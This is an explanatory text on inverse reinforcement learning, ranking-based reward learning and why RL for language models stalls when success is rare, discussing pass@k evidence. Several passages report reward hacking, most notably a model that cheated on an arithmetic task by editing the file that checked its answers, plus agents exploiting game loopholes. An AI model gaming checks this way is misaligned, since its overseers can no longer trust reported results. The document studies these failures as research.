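Suppose people packing fragile glasses can handle at most 10 a minute, and break none at that speed. A robot can handle 20 a minute without breaking any, or 40 a minute if it breaks half. One candidate reward gives a point for each glass handled. The other also subtracts five points for each glass broken.

| Packer | Handled per minute | Broken per minute | Reward for speed only | Reward with breakage penalty |
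|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow person | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast person | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot at moderate speed | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Robot at full speed | 40 | 20 | 40 | −60 |

Both rewards fit the human demonstrations perfectly, but full speed is optimal under one and half speed under the other. More recordings of people would not help tell them apart, because people never work fast enough to break anything. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every behaviour equally good.

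This ambiguity affects any algorithm that learns from behaviour alone. Brown, Goo and Niekum cite proofs that behaviour cannot identify the correct reward, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) therefore trained policies that hedge across the rewards that remain plausible, instead of trying to find the single correct one. A hedging robot would pack 20 glasses a minute, which is acceptable under both rewards, but it would lose some performance if breakages turned out not to matter. To do better, a method needs information that the raw actions don't contain.

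### Ranking the demonstrations

People can supply some of that information by judging which of two attempts is better. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined such comparisons with demonstrations to train agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent began by imitating an expert. An annotator then compared pairs of clips from the agent's play, each under two seconds long. A reward model was fitted to these choices, and the agent trained on it by RL. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that used the true score to choose between clips.

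With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, Pong and Enduro. Those superhuman scores came mostly from the comparisons, since demonstrations made no significant difference in Pong and worsened the results in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly. Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in those two games.

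T-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and colleagues, needs no judge during training. It starts from a set of recordings ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give each screen image a reward $r(s)$, so that better recordings get higher totals. For a recording $\tau_j$ that ranks above $\tau_i$, it maximises the Bradley–Terry probability

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j}r(s)-\sum_{s\in\tau_i}r(s)\Big).$$

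The reward now has to score better attempts above worse ones, but it no longer has to score any of them highly. If drivers who park 60, 50 and 40 cm from the kerb are ranked in that order from worst to best, a reward that rises towards the kerb fits the ranking and can keep rising at distances closer than 40 cm. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve recordings for each. The demonstrators were RL agents at different stages of training, ranked by their true scores, and the researchers hid the on-screen score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games, and five of those appear here along with the one game where it did not.

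| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

These demonstrators were very weak. The human expert in Ibarz and colleagues' work scored 101,120 in Seaquest, so T-REX was still far below human level there even though it beat the best recording. The Q\*bert score is also doubtful evidence that T-REX inferred the aim well. The learned reward matched the true score poorly in that game, and the agent got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appears in none of the recordings.

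When trained on recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires finding a way through a maze. Another test used online workers' rankings of the original recordings instead of rankings by true score. The workers judged between 59% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

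Brown, Goo and Niekum then removed the human ranking as well. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator by ordinary imitation and makes the clone take random actions some fraction of the time. They assumed that more randomness means worse play, so they ranked the clone's attempts by the amount of randomness in each. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (seven Atari games and two simulated robots), although in Q\*bert it did so through a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The published scores are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

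Comparisons narrow down the possible rewards quickly if they are varied enough. The D-REX paper proves that each random comparison halves the expected range of reward weights, so about seven remove 99% of it. But comparisons between human packers are not random in this sense. Both rewards in the glass example rank the packers identically, so a thousand such comparisons would not distinguish the two rewards.

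Added noise might reveal some harms, because a robot arm that moves at random will drop glasses, and D-REX would learn to associate broken glass with bad performance. Noise could not reveal a harm that arises only from extreme competence, such as packing so fast that the machinery wears out, because a noisy imitation of a person never packs that fast.

### Estimating who is skilled at what

Ranking whole recordings is crude when a demonstrator is good at one part of a task and bad at another. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) treats each person as a noisy version of one shared, ideal policy $\pi^*$. In a task with $A$ possible actions, a simple form of the model for demonstrator $i$ is

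$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{A},$$

where the expertise $\rho_i(s)$ lies between 0, for pure guessing, and 1. It varies with the state, so a chess player can be expert in openings and a beginner in endgames. Training adjusts the ideal policy and everyone's expertise together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

Suppose one of ten possible actions is right. A player with expertise 0.8 picks it 82% of the time and picks any given wrong action 2% of the time. A player with expertise 0.1 picks the right action 19% of the time and any given wrong one 9% of the time. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds that the better player is right are $(0.82\times0.09)/(0.02\times0.19)$, or about 19 to 1, whereas a plain imitator would count their choices equally.

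The model needs no labels of who is skilled, because it assigns high expertise to people whose actions fit the common pattern. Beliaev and colleagues report that it outperformed competing imitation methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess, by an average of 7%. They also report that the learned policy can outperform even the best demonstrator by filtering out individual errors, much like the low-temperature chess models described earlier. The model does not infer a reward, and if most people share a mistake, it will assign low expertise to the one person who avoids it.

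### Beating every demonstrator on every cost

Designers often know which quantities a machine should keep low, even if they can't say how much each one matters. Ziebart and colleagues use this knowledge. Suppose a trip is judged on $K$ of these quantities, such as minutes taken and number of jolts, and let $f_k(\xi)$ be the value of quantity $k$ in trip $\xi$. If the machine's trip is no worse than a person's on every quantity, it is at least as good overall for any non-negative weights, so nobody needs to know the weights. The weights may even differ between demonstrators.

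A single trip that beats everyone on everything may not exist. Training therefore minimises the *subdominance*, which measures how far the machine's trip $\xi$ is from beating a person's trip $\tilde\xi$ by a safe margin:

$$\mathrm{subdom}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)]+1\big).$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$, which are also learned, set the margin required for each cost. Suppose $\alpha_k=1$ and the machine needs 8 minutes with 7 jolts. If a person took 10 minutes with 6 jolts, the time term is 0 and the jolt term is 2, so training pushes the machine towards a smoother ride. If the person took 20 minutes with 15 jolts, both terms are 0. Bad demonstrations therefore have no effect on training, whereas under feature matching they would have pulled the machine towards the average.

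Ziebart and colleagues tested this on moving a computer cursor to a target. The learned behaviour was better than 78% of the human demonstrations on every cost at once. A standard inverse RL method did so for 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed some poor demonstrations. The learned behaviour therefore improved on most of the demonstrations, though on a task that people do easily.

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) assume that people settle for acceptable results and rarely aim for the best. They train a neural-network policy directly on the subdominance, without first fitting a reward. Their method can also compare parts of a trajectory, so a skilful landing after a clumsy flight still sets a standard to beat. They report that the learned behaviour was guaranteed to be acceptable to demonstrators much more often than behaviour from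 earlier methods, though its true reward was only competitive with that of those methods.

The guarantee covers only the costs the designer lists. If breakages are on the list, the glass-packing robot would have to match the human record of zero, so it would choose 20 a minute. If the designer forgot them, full speed would dominate every human packer. The method is also conservative, because it does not count a huge reduction in one cost as an improvement if another cost rises slightly, even if every demonstrator would accept that trade.

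### Why a detour through a reward can help

Fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it seems wasteful, because the reward model can't contain more information about human wishes than the data used to train it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that this two-step method gives the same result as training the policy directly if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, meaning that each possible reward corresponds to one possible policy. Direct preference optimisation relies on this correspondence.

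They argue that the detour works because judging is often simpler than doing. A rule that recognises a good answer can be much simpler than a policy that produces one, and identifying a simpler rule can take fewer human examples. In the earlier bound for behavioural cloning, the number of demonstrations needed grew with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. If the same holds for rewards, choosing among a thousand candidate rewards takes about a thirtieth of the data needed to choose among $10^{100}$ policies. RL then finds a policy by trial and error, which requires computation but no further human data.

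Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using human preferences. RL-style training on the model's own outputs beat direct training on the fixed data, but the advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long and so hardly harder to write than to judge. The argument carries over to demonstrations only if the data single out the right simple rule, since more than one rule can be simple, as in the glass example, where both rewards are very simple.

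### Rewards from demonstrations for language models

Two systems from 2026 learn a reward for a language model from example answers, with no human comparisons. Both train a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that an answer came from the demonstrators and not from the model. The language model earns more reward the more its answers resemble demonstrations. If $\rho(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ are the frequencies with which demonstrators and model produce answers with features $z$, the ideal discriminator is

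$$D^*(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}.$$

A feature that is three times as common in the model's answers as in the demonstrations gets 0.25, so the reward discourages that feature. Once the frequencies match, $D^*$ is 0.5 for every answer and the reward has no further effect. If the discriminator stays close to $D^*$ as the model changes, the reward therefore trains the model to match the demonstrators on the chosen features, but not to surpass them.

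Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use eight features that a person can inspect: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. Although the title refers to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments. It produced 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, which the researchers used to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the resulting answers with those of the original Qwen model. The win rates exclude ties.

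| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then RL on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Imitation, then learned reward | 85.8% |

The learned reward thus captured information in the demonstrations that imitation had missed. Simply maximising the two quality scores made the imitator worse, so the feature weights learned from the demonstrations mattered. The result held only partly for a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where the learned reward raised the imitator from 50.1% to 61.8%, but maximising the two scores reached 75.9%.

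These figures don't compare the trained model with GPT-5.1, so they are not evidence that it outdid its demonstrator. One experiment shows what can happen when a reward lets a model score above its demonstrators. The researchers trained the discriminator once and then left it unchanged. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (the word fragments that language models write), because the discriminator had associated length with expertise. By the end, a GPT-5.1 answer outscored one from the trained model only about 8% of the time. Yet the trained model's win rate against the original model was just 58.1%, far below what imitation alone had achieved. Retraining the discriminator on recent answers kept the average length near 650 tokens. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same problem with a frozen reward model in three Atari games, where agents pushed up its predictions while their true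 scores fell.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid asking the discriminator to recognise correct answers. A verifier does that, and the reward is the product

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the verifier}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator sees. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, and a right answer earns more if a person might have written it.

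For bug fixing, the researchers trained a model on 22,000 faulty programs with human repairs. With the combined reward, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the verifier alone. The verifier-only model tended to rewrite whole programs, while the combined reward kept edits about as small as the human ones. A model trained on the discriminator alone also made small edits but fixed no more bugs than before training. The discriminator had learned what human repairs look like but not what makes them work, so in this case judging correctness was not simple enough to learn from demonstrations.

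In story writing, where a language model's preference replaced the verifier, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, still well short of parity at 50%. Training on the preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human stories.

The last test was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. With the combined reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model cheated about 1% of the time. With the verifier alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model did not prevent this at any strength tested. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them contained the same cheat. The discriminator could still discourage cheating, presumably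 because cheating became far more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations.

None of the three experiments shows a model surpassing its demonstrators. The model fixed 65% of the bugs, while people had fixed all of them. It lost to human authors most of the time, and its arithmetic was not compared with o4-mini's. Training on the combined reward could still produce a model that surpasses its demonstrators, because a verifier can accept solutions that no demonstrator could have found. But this depends on the verifier, and because the combined reward is a product, it is zero on a task where every attempt fails, however good the demonstrations are.

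## Why reinforcement learning stalls when success is rare

Even a perfect verifier can leave RL with nothing to learn from. A proof checker can correctly reject a thousand failed proofs of a theorem without indicating which one came closest. The policy therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can improve it.

### Groups that contain only failures

Much current RL for language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes $n$ attempts at the same problem, and the verifier gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The advantage of each attempt is then

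$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's advantage is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. The gradient is also zero when all eight succeed, but then there is little left to learn.

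A group is therefore informative only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-p^{n}-(1-p)^{n}.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Chance that eight attempts are informative | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 229 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 2,300 |

In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts at each problem. Early in training, all eight attempts failed in up to about 95% of these groups. The share of attempts that contributed to an update stayed below 60% throughout, and late in training the model still failed every attempt on about a fifth of the problems. Developers sometimes drop problems that are too hard, but Li and colleagues object that this stops the model from practising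 what it cannot yet do.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), avoids the zero gradient but doesn't solve the problem of rare success. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction instead of the group's average. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that PPO still updates after a group of failures but has no success to reinforce.

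When successes are rare, GRPO gives each one a lot of weight. If a fraction $q$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of about $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 7.9 when one in 64 does. This helps if the success came from sound reasoning, but a verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which a model was trained on one problem at a time and tested on others. Of the problems that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts, some improved the model, but many made it worse, sometimes worse than it had been before training. On one geometry problem, the model earned its reward by writing the number 40 without any reasoning.

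### Assigning credit over long tasks

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. A policy that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 1.2% of attempts and a 50-step task in about one attempt in 70,000. An attempt with 49 correct steps out of 50 gets zero reward, the same as an attempt with no correct steps.

A single score at the end also doesn't show which steps mattered. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, so a failed attempt makes its good steps less likely along with its bad ones. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a long conversation can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices. RL's famous successes in games such as Go and StarCraft involved 250 to 3,000 actions.

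Comparing attempts at the same problem recovers some of the missing information. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ attempts succeed, and a particular step appears in $k^{+}$ of the successes and $k^{-}$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of every attempt that contains the step gives a total proportional to

$$\frac{k^{+}}{m}-\frac{k^{-}}{n-m}.$$

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) explain why GRPO can filter out useless steps better than imitating successful attempts does. They score a step by how often it appears in successes minus how often it appears in failures. A step that appears in every success and half of the failures scores 0.5, so training makes it more likely, while a harmless habit that is equally common in both scores zero.

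The filter works poorly when success is rare. If only one attempt in the group succeeds, every step in that attempt scores above zero unless all the failed attempts included it too. Training then reinforces irrelevant steps along with the decisive one, and it takes more successes to separate them.

### What the base model has to cover

Coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good solutions. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that poor coverage puts a floor under the computation RL needs. They measure it by

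$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy under the usual KL penalty. A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the best policy almost always solves a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, $C$ is about 100. If the base model solves it one time in a million, $C$ is about a million. This is roughly how many answers one would have to draw from the base model before a good one appeared.

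In their framework, an algorithm can obtain answers only by sampling from the base model or an adjusted version of it. It can then ask for the reward of any answer it has sampled. Leaving out constants and some technical conditions, the number of samples it needs satisfies

$$T_{\mathrm{comp}}\ \gtrsim\ \min\big\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The second term appears because a strong penalty limits how far even the best policy can move from the base model. Since every sample takes time, this is also a lower bound on the running time of any algorithm in the framework. The exception is an algorithm that asks for the reward of a large share of all possible answers, which is hopeless for long texts.

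The number of rewards needed has no such lower bound. An earlier algorithm that seeks out informative answers needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rewards, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall. Coverage does not appear in this formula, but nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently. Methods that only sample from the current policy can need about $\min\{C, e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ samples and equally many rewards.

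The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer. An algorithm can either sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about $C$ draws, or search for parameter settings that make the answer likely, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with $d$. Either way, most of the effort goes into finding the answer, since scoring it takes only one query.

Foster and his co-authors also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It draws many answers from the base model but obtains rewards for a pair of answers only when the pair differs enough from those it has already scored. This would suit tasks where checking an answer takes a lot of time or computation, as formal verification sometimes does.

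The result concerns a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, much like a network with every layer frozen except the last. It doesn't apply when demonstrations supply good answers.

Exploring one step at a time can also reduce the number of samples needed. Under a further assumption about the best policy, that number depends on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole answers. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half. The whole answer appears about once in a million samples, but a learner that can tell which partial answers are worth continuing finds each correct token in two tries on average.

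### Sparse and dense rewards on the same problem

A dense reward provides that kind of guidance by scoring partial progress. Clay and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards after deliberately changing how likely a model was to succeed. One test used a problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

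$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0.$$

The left side factorises into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so there are two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. Both include $(0,0)$, so the answer is $67+51-1=117$.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and made two altered copies. They fine-tuned one on the correct answer to make that answer more likely, and trained the other to make it less likely. They then trained all three versions with RL on this problem.

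The sparse reward was 1 for answering 117 and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate pair. These were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later milestones earning more to keep the model being trained from stopping at the easy ones. An answer of 117 earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. The dense reward also penalised repeating the same reasoning and failing to give a properly formatted final answer.

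| Starting model | Correct before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Probability lowered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the experiment by Clay and his co-authors, a dense reward made an uncommon success reliable. That is valuable, but it is narrower than their conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. The base model already succeeded in 3.9% of attempts. At that rate, about 27% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and 64 attempts would find the answer 92% of the time.

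The version with the lowered probability is a better test of behaviour that is almost absent, and it never answered correctly under either reward. Its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for an answer of 118, so it seems to have relearned much of the argument without the final answer. The researchers trained and tested on the same problem, so the scores don't show whether the models improved at mathematics in general.

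Their other task was to produce an exact line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. Here the dense reward measured how few single-character edits would turn the model's output into the target. These are the results for the unmodified models:

| Model | Correct before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
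| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-1.7B best supports the researchers' conclusion, since the dense reward raised its success rate from less than 1% to almost 50%. But every model that started at 0%, in either task, finished at 0%. Qwen2-7B also succeeded with the sparse reward after about 40 training steps without progress, although its starting success rate was slightly lower than the unmodified model's on the AIME problem. A low starting success rate therefore cannot be the whole reason sparse training stalled on that problem.

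Setting the milestones also required someone who already knew how to solve the problem. On a superhuman task, nobody may know which intermediate steps deserve credit, and rewarding the wrong ones would steer the model towards the wrong solution.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. For a problem with success rate $p$, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$ of attempts, count the $c$ successes and estimate pass@k as

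$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a success.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%. RL can therefore make a model much more useful to someone who wants one answer but less useful to someone who can check a hundred.

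A high pass@k shows that a model is likely to succeed within $k$ attempts, but a pass@k of zero does not show that it can never succeed. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large. The dispute is therefore about what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts.

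Lucky guesses can also inflate pass rates at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and his co-authors checked the base model's reasoning by hand on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Guessing is less of a problem for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by accident. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes pass rates at large $k$ as a natural but imperfect stand-in for what a base model can do.

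### Whether RL adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, the RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at $k=128$. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions added new ways of reasoning.

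Another 2025 paper, *ProRL*, took the opposite view. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise it, prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

Oh and colleagues found more evidence of concentration in 2026, when they compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of tasks that require using tools over several steps. They gave the base models a simple prompt and a more forgiving way of calling tools. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its post-trained version.

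Post-training raised the share of WebShop tasks that Gemma solved on every attempt from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share that Gemma never solved from 12.4% to 44%. Larger models lost the advantage of post-training after fewer attempts. The 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the smallest base model did not do so within 128.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because the models' developers have not fully disclosed their training methods. The post-trained models also ran without their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before acting, so the main results may understate what they can do. In a smaller experiment that isolated RL better, PPO training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%.

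*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a related model, strengthening a few internal features, mostly related to formatting, reproduced about 80% of the gain from RL. Training for 2,000 more steps modestly improved reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when the researchers ignored formatting. The 29 problems provide little evidence about hard tasks, since the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average.

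*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 AIME problems, which are much harder. RL raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the advantage disappeared by $k=256$, where the RL-trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%.

The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the RL-trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at $k=256$, clearly more than the RL-trained model alone, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. RL had therefore taught the model some useful choices that were not reflected in its own pass@256. Zhang, Lu and their co-authors add that this doesn't establish that RL creates reasoning the base model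 could never produce.

By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying RL to early versions of a model, before pre-training was complete, raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. But base models often overtake RL-trained ones only at much larger $k$, so these results don't show whether the gain would persist beyond 32 attempts.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. A problem that a model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on it cannot raise that figure, but can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. In their run, training beyond the fifth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from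 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen, Zheng and their co-authors also tracked individual problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that had previously been solvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no observed success, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such updates can only make the failed attempts less likely, so they require a training rule that, unlike GRPO, does not subtract the group's average reward.

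The clearest case of RL adding something comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who controlled all of their model's training data. They trained a small model on an artificial language of letter strings, where each rule replaces a group of letters with one letter. If the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc* and finally *a*. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if the final letter was right. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit within that limit.

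The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries, but after RL it solved some of them within 16 tries. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*. The researchers could verify these shortcuts because they knew every rule.

They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. The starting model rarely solved problems that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts per problem. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

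In both experiments, the length limit created much of the difficulty. The base models knew the individual steps and might have solved more problems if allowed longer outputs. RL taught them to combine those steps, but this depended on their earlier training. When the letter-string model had seen many single replacements but few sequences of them, RL produced hardly any shortcuts.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. RL often concentrates a model's outputs on solutions it can already find, but it can also teach the model to combine familiar steps into solutions that the base model almost never produces. Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they do not establish a limit on what RL can achieve at larger scale.

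The letter-string model also learned its shortcuts on problems it could sometimes solve, and then used them on harder ones. Most of its training problems came from the easiest level, where the base model could solve half of a test set within 64 attempts, and none came from the two hardest levels. Training curricula that start with easier tasks are based on the same idea.

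## Making rare success easier to learn from

When a verifier is accurate but the model rarely passes it, developers can keep the verifier and make successes more frequent during training. This takes extra information or computation, and on a superhuman task some of the usual sources, such as people who already know the solution, are unavailable.

### Spending more attempts on hard tasks

The simplest remedy needs only more computation. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts that gives a chance $\tau$ of at least one success is

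$$n=\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.05$, that chance is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) recommends estimating $p$ for the hardest tasks in a trial run and using this formula to choose the group size, which is the number of attempts per task.

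The researchers tested the idea on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. A task can take dozens of turns, and the agent earns 1 if the final state passes every test and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 90 tasks. At each of 90 training steps, the model attempted every task, including the hardest, 32 times, for a total of 259,200 attempts.

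Training repeatedly on the same few tasks can make a model's attempts so alike that groups of attempts no longer contain both successes and failures. To prevent this, Pu and colleagues kept a small KL penalty and used each batch of attempts for only one update. They also gave equal weight to every token the model wrote. The usual averaging gives less weight to each token in a long attempt, and long attempts are often those where the agent recovers from a mistake.

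On 168 test tasks, the base model succeeded 32.4% of the time and the trained model 83.2%. On 417 harder ones, some involving apps absent from training, the success rate rose from 19.7% to 66.1%. The researchers then retrained the model with one part of the recipe changed at a time. These scores are for the easier test set, with a lower limit on turns:

| Training recipe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
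| Full recipe | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% |
| Less weight per token for long attempts | 74.1% |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1% |

The row for eight attempts overstates the effect of group size, because that model also trained on a quarter as many attempts in total. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, removing the hardest tasks made the model worse, whereas earlier researchers using small groups had found such tasks harmful.

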